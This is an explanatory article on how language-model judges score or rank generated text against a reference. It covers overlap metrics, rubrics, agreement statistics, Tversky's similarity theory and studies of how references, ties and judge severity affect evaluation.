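# Ranking or scoring: how a model judges generated text against a reference

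## Judging a generated text against a reference

Reference-based evaluation compares a machine-written text, called the candidate, with a reference, which is a text that someone already accepts as right. The reference may be a professional translation, an examiner's model solution, or the message a person really sent. The judge is the person or model that compares the two. Since 2023, developers have increasingly used a large language model as the judge. They put the candidate and the reference into a prompt, ask how close the two are, and record the answer.

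A model can judge generated text against a reference by scoring or ranking. In scoring, it gives one candidate a mark on a fixed scale. In ranking, it compares several candidates and puts them in order, or just picks the one closest to the reference.

Suppose a friend asks Nadia whether she will come to the lake on Saturday. Her real reply, the reference, is "Can't, my sister's moving flat and I promised to carry boxes. Sunday instead?" A model imitating Nadia writes reply A, the candidate. An experimenter places replies B, C and D beside it as distractors, or wrong options.

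| | Reply | Words that also occur in the reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (candidate) | Sorry, helping family with a move on Saturday. Could we go the day after? | 0 of 14 |
| B (distractor) | Can't wait! My sister's coming and I promised to carry the picnic boxes. Sunday too? | 10 of 15 |
| C (distractor) | Can't, I'm working all weekend. | 1 of 5 |
| D (distractor) | Who else is going? | 0 of 4 |

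### From counting words to asking a model

The right-hand column is a crude version of the oldest automatic method. *Bleu* (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002) introduced the best-known form of this method, for machine translation. For each length from one to four words, BLEU calculates the share of the candidate's word sequences that also occur in the reference. It then takes the geometric mean of the four shares and penalises candidates that are too short. BLEU works well for comparing whole translation systems. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) tabulated the Pearson correlation between BLEU and human ratings from a 2018 translation evaluation. The correlation (1 when two sets of numbers rise together in a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relation) exceeded 0.94 in twelve of fourteen language directions, and both exceptions involved Turkish.

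Good replies to the same message may share few words, whereas competent translations of the same sentence tend to overlap. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) scored generated replies against the reply a person had written, then compared those scores with human ratings of quality. On Twitter conversations, the best overlap measure had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the human ratings. On technical conversations about the Ubuntu operating system, no measure had a correlation distinguishable from zero. Ratings from two random halves of the human raters correlated at about 0.95.

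In their leading example, someone suggests a film, the real reply turns the idea down, and the model's reply welcomes it. The model's reply is reasonable but gets a BLEU score of 0. That score is fair as a measure of closeness to the reference, since an enthusiastic yes is far from a refusal, but it is a bad measure of whether the reply is good. Reply A is a clearer case against counting words, because it means nearly what Nadia meant but shares no word with her message, while B accepts the invitation in words that come mostly from her refusal.

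Zhang and colleagues proposed BERTScore, which does not require identical words. A neural network called BERT turns each token (a word or part of one) into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding words. BERTScore pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, measured by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The average similarity of these best matches over the reference's tokens is the recall R, the average over the candidate's tokens is the precision P, and the usual summary is F = 2PR/(P + R). BERTScore handles paraphrase much better than exact word matching does. Given the reference "people like foreign cars", BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", a kind of mistake BERTScore was designed to avoid.

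Negation is harder, because a sentence and its denial use almost the same words in almost the same context. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) gives the pair "Jan goes to work" and "Jan does not go to work", which embedding measures will probably treat as similar. In *MedMeta* (2026), Ha, Favre and Portet had models write the conclusion of a medical meta-analysis from the abstracts of its source studies, then write it again after the factual claims in the abstracts were reversed. Three language-model judges scored the results against the real conclusion using a rubric, and the average score for Gemini Flash 2.5 fell from 3.16 to 1.01 out of 5. The new conclusions were still coherent, so the low scores evidently reflect the reversed facts.

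*BALSAM* (Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues, 2025) compared all three kinds of measure on Arabic tasks. Three people and a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored each output from 0 to 3 against a known answer. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.918 with the people's average, compared with 0.184 for BERTScore, 0.134 for BLEU and 0.111 for ROUGE, an overlap measure from summarisation. The comparison somewhat favours the judge, because a model had trimmed each output down to the bare answer before the judge scored it. With the same trimming, the correlations rise to 0.346 for BERTScore, 0.186 for BLEU and 0.326 for ROUGE. Output length partly explains the low correlations. The overlap measures ranked a small model, SILMA-9B, first, largely because it gave short answers, such as "Paris" where other models wrote 25 words or more. The judge ranked it in the lower third.

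Overlap measures still work where the wording is more or less fixed. *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions about local knowledge, compared whole systems on text questions and found correlations above 0.85 between overlap measures and human ratings of correctness, probably because so many answers are names. On individual answers the correlations were lower, and language-model judges did best, at around 0.6 to 0.8. On 45 solutions to German legal problems, *BenGER* (2026) found that BLEU correlated with human grades at 0.70 and sentence embeddings at only 0.32. The graders used a rubric built on the reference solution, so some correlation with overlap was to be expected.

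Many published judges rate quality without a reference, and this makes a large difference. *RAVEL* (2026) measured how often a judge and human raters preferred the same one of two texts. When the task was to write a whole text, they agreed 92% of the time with a reference and a rubric, 72% without the rubric, and 56% without the reference, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. The benefit depends on the task. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a reference raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 40% to 80% when it judged whether a long piece of reasoning had reached the right answer. When the question was which of two medical reviews offered more insight, a reference raised the same model's accuracy by two points and lowered that of Qwen3-32B (without its thinking mode) by more than five. Findings about judges without a reference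 therefore can't be assumed to apply to judges with one.

### The two protocols on one example

In a forced choice, the prompt contains the friend's message, Nadia's real reply, and replies A to D in some order. The judge must pick the reply closest to Nadia's, with no ties allowed, and a sensible judge picks A.

In scoring, which papers also call pointwise evaluation, the prompt holds the message, the real reply, reply A alone and a rubric, a written description of what each mark requires:

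- 5: same answer, reason and suggestion, in much the same manner
- 4: same answer and suggestion, but a detail or the manner differs
- 3: same answer, but the reason or the suggestion differs or is missing
- 2: on the topic, but a different answer or none
- 1: unrelated to the reference

Reply A gets a 4. It declines because of a family move and proposes Sunday, but it leaves out the sister and the boxes, and its tone is stiffer than the reference's. If the judge also scores the distractors, C gets a 3, and B and D each get a 2.

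A judge can also rank the replies instead of choosing just one. In pairwise ranking, it compares two replies at a time, which takes six comparisons for four replies. In listwise ranking, it sees three or more replies in one prompt and returns an order, such as A, C, B, D. It now has to rank B against D, which the rubric scored equally. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, write all of this as one function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where n is the number of candidates in the prompt and R is a score, an order or a selection.

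Scoring twenty candidates individually takes twenty judgments and ranking them together takes one long list, but comparing every pair takes 190 comparisons. Sorting methods could avoid most of those comparisons if the judge's preferences were reliably transitive, but *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Scores and direct comparisons can also conflict. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) points out that an output with a score of 5 may still lose to one with a score of 4 when the same judge compares them directly.

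### Three uses

Judging against a reference is most often used to check a free-form answer against a known one. String matching can accept wrong answers and reject right ones. *CLEV* (2025) describes a case where "1944" matched, although the model's answer gave it as the start of a war and the reference gave it as the end. It also reports that strict matching handles answers badly when they are more or less detailed than the reference, such as "British writer" for William Shakespeare.

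A model can also judge an imitation of a person's writing, as with Nadia, against what the person really wrote. The TwinVoice benchmark does this both by choosing and by scoring.

The third comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that responds to certain inputs, such as mentions of cities. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe features in words, and used GPT-4.1-mini to compare each description with a "gold" one from Neuronpedia, a public database of features. The prompt tells the judge to give a single score from 1 (completely unrelated) to 5 (the same or highly similar), and to choose 5 if it is unsure between 4 and 5. It includes an example for each score. For instance, "jazz musicians and concerts" against "references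 to music" is a 4, and "Shakespeare's plays" against "works by Shakespeare" is a 5. The researchers then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

To check the judge, they showed one person 100 pairs of predictions, each prediction beside its gold description, and asked which was better or whether the two were equal. The person's verdict matched the judge's marks in 64 cases and was the opposite in 3. Partial credit for near misses raises agreement to 81.25%. They compared rankings because the person and the judge might work from different baselines, so the check doesn't show whether a 4 from the judge is also a 4 for a person. They also looked at 100 descriptions that had received the lowest mark. About 27% were plain errors by the model that wrote them. In 43.5%, the gold description itself was poor, a problem the judge can't fix by comparing more carefully.

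### Measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the simplest measure of how often a model judge and a person agree. If they each label the same 100 replies "close" or "not close" and give the same label to 90, they agree on 90%.

The flip rate is the share of a judge's judgements that change when something irrelevant changes, usually the order of the options. If a judge compares 50 pairs of replies, then compares them again in reverse order and picks a different reply in 12 pairs, its flip rate is 24%. It requires no human labels because it compares the judge only with itself, so a low flip rate does not show that the judge is right. A judge that always picked the first option, an extreme case of position bias, would give the same answers to identical prompts but flip on every pair when the order was reversed.

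Cohen's kappa corrects percentage agreement for chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) gives the standard formula, κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. In the example above, with 90% agreement, if both raters call half the replies close, pₑ is 0.5 and κ is 0.80. If both call 90 of the 100 replies close, pₑ rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and κ falls to 0.44 even though agreement is still 90%. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) left kappa out because of this effect, since the labels were deliberately lopsided in one of its validation sets, where human agreement reached 49 out of 50. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected ten studies with kappas between judges and experts from 0.59 to 0.88, though these covered a range of healthcare tasks, not specifically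 comparisons with a reference.

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, compares only the order in which two sets of scores rank the same items. It runs from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order). Without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that ρ can equal 1 even when the intervals between scores differ across the two sets.

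Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among raters as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the marks were paired at random. It works with any number of raters and can give small disagreements less weight than large ones. *VEX-Bench* (2026) follows the convention that an alpha of 0.800 or more indicates reliable agreement, and an alpha from 0.667 up to 0.800 indicates tentative agreement.

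Suppose a person gives four replies the marks 5, 4, 3 and 2. A strict judge gives 4, 3, 2 and 1. A second judge gives 5, 4, 2 and 3, which swaps the last two.

| Measure | Strict judge | Swapping judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage agreement | 0% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | 0.33 |
| Spearman's ρ | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's α (squared distances) | 0.71 | 0.83 |

For the strict judge, each pair of marks differs by 1, so Dₒ is 1. The average squared difference over all possible pairs of the eight marks is 3.43, so α = 1 − 1/3.43 = 0.71.

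Spearman's ρ puts the strict judge ahead and the other three measures put it behind, because they measure different things. Kappa measures whether two raters give the same label more often than they would by chance, and its value depends on the mix of labels. A rank correlation measures whether they put the answers in the same order, so a judge that scores every answer one mark too low isn't penalized. Kappa and rank correlation also differ in real grading. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three human examiners marked the same 15 Thai bar-exam answers. One pair had a Spearman correlation of 0.55 and a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, of 0.38. Another pair had 0.34 and 0.29.

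Agreement with people is usually reported as a percentage or a kappa for forced choices and as a correlation for marks, which makes it hard to choose between the protocols by comparing their figures. If a judge has a kappa of 0.55 on its choices and a ρ of 0.70 on its marks, the larger number does not show that its marks are closer to people's judgement. A fair comparison requires converting both kinds of answer to the same form. Chen and colleagues do this for most of their tasks by turning marks and rankings into preferences between two texts, then counting how many match the experts' preferences.

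## What similarity to a reference means

In the lake example, the reference is the message Nadia actually sent, and a candidate does well by matching it. Researchers also use "reference" for texts that a candidate doesn't have to match, and that changes which reply should win.

### Three things called a reference

A reference may be the true text, which the candidate should reproduce. If a model is imitating Nadia, for example, the reference is the one message she sent. Any departure from that message counts against the candidate, even if it is an improvement.

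The reference may instead be a sample answer, one good reply among many. If the task is just to write a sensible reply to the invitation, Nadia's message shows a suitable length and tone, but another writer doesn't have to refuse as she did, so Reply B, which accepts, is perfectly good.

The reference may instead be a competing text that the candidate has to beat. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses two tests of this kind for chat models, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, in which a judge compares each model's output with GPT-4's output for the same instruction. The candidate gets no credit for resembling the reference. A judge might prefer Reply A to Nadia's own message because it apologises, or rank it lower because it is vaguer.

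| Reply | Nadia's message as true text | As sample answer | As rival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word-for-word copy | Perfect | Good | Tie |
| A: declines, suggests the day after | Close | Good | Could win or lose |
| B: accepts | Wrong | Good | Could win or lose |
| D: "Who else is going?" | Wrong | Acceptable | Probably loses |

### Content, reasoning and style

Even when the reference is the true text, a candidate can be close to it in one respect and far from it in another. Nadia's message has content (she can't come on Saturday and suggests Sunday), reasoning (her sister is moving and she made a promise) and a style (short and clipped, with no greeting). Consider three more candidates:

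- E: "Can't, got a work thing. Sunday instead?"
- F: "Unfortunately I must decline, as I have promised to carry boxes for my sister, who is moving flat. Would Sunday suit you?"
- G: "My sister's moving flat and I promised to carry boxes, but she'll manage. See you Saturday!"

| | Content | Reasoning | Style |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| E | Same | Different | Same |
| F | Same | Same | Different |
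| G | Opposite | Same facts, opposite conclusion | Similar |

Under the rubric for the lake example, F gets a 4 and E gets a 3. Someone testing whether a model sounds like Nadia would prefer E, while someone testing whether it can predict what she will do could accept either and would reject only G. A judge prompted only to pick the closest reply has to decide how to weigh Nadia's voice against her actions.

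A prompt can also set the weighting. With the RefMatch prompt by Shi and colleagues, the judge decides which of two outputs is more similar to the reference. It must first identify the essential aspects of the reference, and it must ignore matching words or formatting if the output doesn't follow the instruction. Under a rule like that, G's borrowed phrases wouldn't count in its favor.

### Tversky's account of similarity

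Most psychological theories of similarity once treated objects as points in a space, with dissimilarity as the distance between them. Distance is symmetric, and the distance between two points doesn't depend on what other points are nearby. The psychologist Amos Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, argued that people's judgements violate the first property and that the other objects on offer affect them too. He described each object as a set of features and proposed the contrast model:

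S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

Here S(a, b) is the similarity of a to b. A and B are the feature sets of a and b, A ∩ B contains the features they share, A − B those that only a has, and B − A those that only b has. The function f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights of zero or more. If a is the candidate and b is the reference, α sets the penalty for features the candidate adds and β the penalty for features it leaves out.

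Swapping a and b changes the similarity by a simple amount:

S(a, b) − S(b, a) = (α − β)[f(B − A) − f(A − B)]

Tversky expected people to focus on the subject of the comparison, the a in "a is similar to b", so α should be larger than β. A plain object should then seem more similar to a prominent one than the other way round.

Take reply C, "Can't, I'm working all weekend." Count one feature for declining and one for the work. Nadia's message has four: she declines, her sister is moving, she promised to carry boxes, and she suggests Sunday. They share one feature, C has one of its own, and Nadia's message has three. If each feature counts 1 and θ, α and β are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the similarity of C to Nadia's message is 1 − 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. The similarity of Nadia's message to C is 1 − 1.5 − 0.25 = −0.75. (The scale has no natural zero, so the negative signs mean nothing by themselves.)

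Tversky tested the prediction with 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent. Of 69 Israeli students, 66 preferred the phrasing "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two further groups of 77 rated the same pairs on a 20-point scale, with the order reversed between groups. Average ratings were significantly higher when the prominent country came second. The effect also appeared when people only had to say whether two briefly flashed letters were the same. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard letter contained all the strokes of the other, as E contains F, and 12.4% when it was the other way round.

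For a judge, the asymmetry is a difference in how it treats additions and omissions. Tversky also gave a version of the model that divides the shared features by the shared features plus the weighted differences. With α = 1 and β = 0, this is the share of the candidate's features that the reference also has, which is precision. Swapping the weights gives recall, and setting both to ½ gives the F formula that BERTScore uses. Reply C has a precision of ½, a recall of ¼ and an F score of ⅓. A prompt containing only the question "how similar are these?" doesn't specify which of the three measures to use.

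#### The country choice

Tversky's other experiment used a target and a set of options, the same layout as a forced choice against a reference. Two groups of 35 students saw a target country and picked the most similar of three others. There were 20 pairs of matched sets, and the sets in a pair differed only in one option. Each group saw one set from each pair. In his printed example, the target is Austria:

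| Third option | Chose Sweden | Chose Hungary | Chose third option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| Norway | 14% | 60% | 26% |

Replacing Poland with Norway moved Hungary from second place to first, although Austria, Sweden and Hungary were the same in both sets. Across all the sets, the average shift in the predicted direction was 9 percentage points. Tversky proposed that people sort the options into groups and give more weight to the features that define them. With Norway present, Sweden and Norway form a Nordic pair, which leaves Austria with Hungary. When other students sorted the four countries into pairs, 60% put Austria with Sweden in the Poland set, and 96% put it with Hungary in the Norway set.

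*Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle* (Evers and Lakens, 2014) examines a simpler explanation, that Norway may just take votes from Sweden because people who think Austria resembles a Nordic country now have two to choose from. In the example, the Nordic vote totals 49% in the Poland set and 40% in the Norway set, so most of Sweden's 35-point fall could be vote splitting.

Evers and Lakens repeated the experiments with larger samples and plans registered in advance. They also asked people to rank all the options, which removes vote splitting because everyone must still place Sweden above or below Hungary. The effect averaged 4.75 points in the original choice task. With vote splitting removed, they found no sign of a remaining effect in a combined analysis. FORRT's *Features of similarity*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, gives the remaining effect as 0.41% and records the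 outcome as "mixed". The later evidence is stronger than Tversky's report that his effect survived ranking.

The other options clearly change how often people pick an item, but there is little evidence that they change how similar it seems. In the lake example, a distractor such as "Sorry, family thing on Saturday. Sunday?" could lead people to pick A less often without making A any less similar to Nadia's message. This affects what an accuracy figure means.

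Similarity ratings can also depend on which other pairs are being rated. Tversky had people rate the similarity of neighbouring countries, and average ratings were higher when a list mixed European and American pairs than when it contained pairs from only one continent. A model judge that scores one reply per prompt isn't given such a list. All of these experiments tested people, so they show what to check for in a model judge but don't show that it will behave the same way.

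### What a reference does to a model judge

Shi and colleagues measured how much a reference answer helps a model judge outputs. They took 1,385 pairs of outputs from five datasets in which people had marked the better output, and had 11 open-weight models pick the better one in each pair. Each model saw every pair in both orders, and its accuracy is the share of its choices that matched the human ones. GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of the 11, wrote the references.

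| What the prompt asks for | Reference | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The better output (an earlier study's prompt) | No | 72.3% |
| The better output (the researchers' own prompt) | No | 73.7% |
| The better output, with little advice on using the reference | Yes | 74.0% |
| The output closer to the reference (RefMatch) | Yes | 77.7% |
| The better output, using the reference to check facts and quality (RefEval) | Yes | 79.1% |

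Adding a reference to the earlier prompt raised accuracy by less than two points. The larger gain came from telling the judge how to use it. The RefEval prompt shares most of its wording with the researchers' own prompt without a reference, so the 5.4-point difference between them is a fair estimate of what the reference and its instructions add together.

Average agreement between pairs of judges also rose, from 76.6% to 81.4%. This alone would be weak evidence, since 11 judges following the same flawed reference would also agree more, but their accuracy rose too. A reference also helped with scoring, raising accuracy from 67.8% to 73.6% when the judges scored each output from 1 to 5 and the higher score counted as their choice.

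Weaker judges mostly gained more from a reference. Compared with the researchers' own prompt without a reference, RefEval raised Mistral-7B from 61.2% to 69.6% and Llama-3.1-70B only from 85.6% to 85.9%, while Qwen-2.5-14B fell by about a point. GPT-4o, judging with references it had written itself, rose only from 86.8% to 87.6%, presumably because its own answers added little new information. RefMatch lowered it to 84.6%. The human labels recorded which output was better, but RefMatch treats a sample answer as if it were the true text, so a strong judge may agree with the labels less often because it marks down good outputs that differ from the sample.

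To see whether better references would help strong judges, one of the researchers rewrote 23 of GPT-4o's references without seeing the outputs under comparison. Accuracy on that dataset rose from 86.8% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 86.7% to 88.6% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1's gain is the better evidence, because the 23 cases were ones GPT-4o had previously judged wrongly, so its own score had little room to fall.

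Very small judges may be unable to use a reference. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave three small Qwen 3 models a reference written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had them choose the better of two answers. Without its thinking mode, the reference raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60.1% to 70.3% on difficult chat questions. The 0.6-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 64.0% to 57.1% on ordinary chat questions. Both models' references came from the same source, so reference quality doesn't explain the difference.

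#### Final answers and long surveys

LongJudgeBench, a long-form benchmark from Chen and colleagues, shows how much the effect depends on the task. In one task, with 316 items, a judge decides whether a long piece of reasoning reaches the right final answer. Another task covers 41 computer science topics, each with one survey written by people and three written by machines. Two experts ranked the surveys for structure and for content, and a judge's accuracy is the share of pairs it orders as the experts did. The researchers ran eight judges, counting Qwen3-32B with and without thinking as two.

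| Task | Judges that improved with a reference | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-Max | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answer | 8 of 8 | 0.40 → 0.80 | 0.53 → 0.83 | 0.71 → 0.82 |
| Survey structure | 6 of 8 | 0.23 → 0.42 | 0.71 → 0.82 | 0.42 → 0.31 |
| Survey content | 3 of 8 | 0.28 → 0.17 | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.33 → 0.23 |

The reference improves judgments of final answers because the correct label is defined by whether the response matches the reference answer. A judge given the reference only has to compare two answers instead of solving the problem itself. GPT-4o-mini had the most to gain because it was worst at solving the problems.

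A reference survey shows one good way to organise a topic, and a judge that rewards resemblance to it will mark down other good ways. This could explain why references so often hurt on content. It doesn't fully explain why GPT-5.2 fell on structure from 0.72 with a rubric alone to 0.15 with a rubric and a reference, since six of the eight judges improved there. Something about how GPT-5.2 used the reference seems to be responsible.

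Length may contribute, because the four surveys on a topic average about 115,000 tokens before a reference is added, and the benchmark counts a judge's failure to answer as an error. But GPT-5.2's rank correlation with the experts on structure also fell from 0.14 to −0.29, which suggests that it often ranked the surveys in the wrong order rather than just failing to answer. Chen and colleagues describe their references only in general terms, such as expert-written reports, so it is unclear whether the judge's reference for a topic was the human-written survey among its four candidates. The sample is also small, and the fall from 0.42 to 0.31 amounts to 27 of 246 pairs.

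### Wrong and incomplete references

A reference helps only if the judge follows it, and some judges don't when they assess it as wrong. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. For a question about the best goalkeeper, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with either Jens Lehmann, a plausible alternative, or Joyce John II, a random name. They wrote one candidate to match the original reference and another to match the replacement. A judge that follows instructions should accept the candidate that matches the reference it is given.

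They ran 13 judges on four sets of questions. The differences between judges were largest on SciQ, a set of science questions, with random replacements:

| Judge | Accuracy with original reference | Accuracy with replaced reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

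Most of the errors came from rejecting candidates that matched the replaced reference. To check that the judges' own beliefs were the cause, Lee and colleagues took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and used its wrong answer as the reference. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared. The loss was also smaller for facts that change quickly, about which a model probably has weaker beliefs.

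A more forceful instruction reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2. The choice of model mattered much more than the prompt. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four sets, so the problem may be small in current models.

Whether a judge should ignore a wrong reference depends on what the reference is for. A judge may reach a better verdict by overruling a sample answer that contains an error, but if the reference is the true text, the judge has to follow it, errors included. Suppose Nadia had wrongly written that the lake was closed on Saturday. A faithful imitation would repeat the mistake, and a judge that knew the opening hours might mark it down. Lee and colleagues tested only question answering, so we don't yet know how often this happens with personal messages.

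A reference can also be correct but cover only one reading of the question. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) describes such a case, the only error its researchers found when they checked 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference answered who played the girl in the 2003 film. The candidate said that the two children have no names, and the judge accepted this based on its own knowledge. That verdict is reasonable if the judge is grading whether the candidate answers the question, but wrong if it is grading whether the candidate matches the reference.

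References that are too short cause the opposite error. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about Korean statutes, found that its judge agreed with people 88.3% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the judge wrongly rejected an answer, typically because it gave more specific detail than the brief official answer. In Tversky's terms, the judge's α was too high. The RefEval prompt adds a similar penalty by telling the judge to discourage content beyond the reference. That suits a test of whether an output sticks to its instruction, but it is risky when the reference is incomplete.

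When no reference exists, a judge can first write its own answer and use that as the reference. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that judges then become much better at spotting wrong answers if their own answer is right, but reject correct candidates if it is wrong. Shi and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 73.3% with self-written references and 74.0% with GPT-4o's references in the same prompt.

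References from a weak model did little harm there. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge on four of the datasets, accuracy was 83.2% without a reference, 83.4% with references from the much smaller Tulu-2-7B, and 85.6% with references from GPT-4o. The researchers also tried several references per pair, which makes sense when many answers are good. The judge decided once with each reference, and taking the majority vote improved accuracy by less than one percentage point.

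## What an absolute score measures and what shifts it

In the lake example, the judge can give reply A a 4 without seeing B, C or D, and it could also give all four replies a 1. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this as the advantage of an absolute scale. A comparison can show that one text is better than another but not that both are bad.

For that to be useful, a 4 has to stand for the same level for an imitation of Nadia as for an imitation of her brother, and the same level in March as in September, after the developer has updated the judge. Anyone who averages marks also assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5.

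### Unequal steps

Suppose two models each imitate four of Nadia's messages. Model X scores 3 on all four and Model Y scores 5, 5, 2 and 2, so Y has the higher average, 3.5 to 3. Under the lake rubric, X always gives the right answer but misses her reason or her suggestion, while Y is almost perfect half the time and otherwise gives the wrong answer or none. Someone who mainly cares about the right answer might value the five levels at 0, 1, 6, 7 and 8 instead of 1 to 5. X then averages 6 and Y averages 4.5, so the ranking reverses even though every reply stays at the same level.

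The rubric orders the levels but doesn't fix the distances between them, so the scale is ordinal, not interval. Averages and Pearson correlations depend on those distances, but the share of replies at 3 or above (100% for X, 50% for Y) doesn't. Leaderboards routinely treat ordinal marks as interval data, and according to *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, collecting more data doesn't correct the reversals that result.

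A statistical model can estimate the steps from the marks themselves. The usual choice is the many-facet Rasch model, which comes from educational testing. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, used a version that can be written as

ln(P(c + 1)/P(c)) = q − s − d − t(c)

Here P(c) is the probability that a judge gives mark c, q is the quality of the text, s is the judge's severity, d is the difficulty of getting high marks on the criterion, and t(c) is the threshold between mark c and the next one up. The thresholds don't have to be evenly spaced. If reply A has q = 1 and d = 0, and the threshold between 3 and 4 is 0.5, then a judge with severity 0 is about 1.65 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3. For the same reply, a judge with severity 1 is only 0.61 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the model to ratings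 of hate speech and uses the order of the thresholds to check whether the marks work as ordered levels.

Cong and colleagues fitted the statistical model to ratings of 1,600 news summaries, once for eight people and once for 17 open-weight language models. The raters scored coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, not closeness to a reference. The two sets of quality estimates had a rank correlation of 0.37, or 0.69 with only the expert raters and the larger language models. They then measured how far the scores were from the statistical model's predictions, which accounted for quality, severity, criterion and thresholds. These deviations had a correlation of only 0.09 between people and language models, even with only the experts and larger models. Correcting for severity can therefore bring judges to the same average level and still leave large errors on summaries that people find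 easy to rate. The language models' large deviations were most common on consistency.

### Ties

Judges also tend to use only part of a scale. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts without a reference. On a 1-to-5 scale, two responses picked at random had the same mark 24% to 30% of the time, depending on the judge. Dividing 1 by this share gives the number of equally used levels that would produce as many ties, in this case 3.3 to 4.2. By the same calculation, a 0-to-100 scale was equivalent to only 7.0 to 9.9 levels. The judges used 33 to 37 of its 101 values, and between 75% and nearly 100% of their marks were multiples of five.

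Ties matter most when someone uses marks to pick the best response. Each prompt had about four responses, and on the 1-to-5 scale at least two of them shared the top mark in 60% to 66% of prompts. The choice between the tied responses is then random. A tie isn't necessarily a mistake, since two responses can deserve the same mark, as B and D do.

Some measures of agreement hide ties. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Suppose the true order, from best to worst, is a, b, c, and a judge accepts a and b but rejects c. It gets two pairs right and ties the third, so the plain version, τa, is 2/3. A common variant, τb, adjusts for ties and gives 0.82, even though someone relying on these verdicts to choose the best would pick a only half the time. When Gondara and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-4's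 scores, accept-or-reject verdicts had the highest τb of the five formats tested and the lowest τa.

The number of ties depended almost entirely on the scale rather than the judge, so giving the judge a reference would probably not remove them.

### Severity

The strict judge in the earlier table of agreement measures ranked four replies exactly as a person did but gave each of them one mark less. Something similar happened on a larger scale in *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which took 178 requests that users had sent to a commercial scientific agent and ran each with nine models, for a total of 1,602 runs. Three judge models inspected the files left by every run and scored it from 0 to 10 without a reference. A score of 8 means that a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits.

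The judges mostly agreed on the order. Kendall's W, which is 0 when several rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical, was 0.955 for their rankings of the nine models. On the 1,602 individual runs, the average rank correlation between two judges was lower, at 0.83. They disagreed about which models reached level 8:

| Judge | Average mark for a run | Models averaging 8 or more | Individual marks of 8 or more |
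| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.37 | None | 38.9% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.24 | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 6.38 | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% |

Averaging the three judges' scores gives another answer, with only GPT-5.6 Sol above the line at 8.04. The judges also disagreed about first place, despite the high W. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked itself first, while the other two put Claude Opus 5 first. All three put the same four models in the bottom four places, which helps keep W high.

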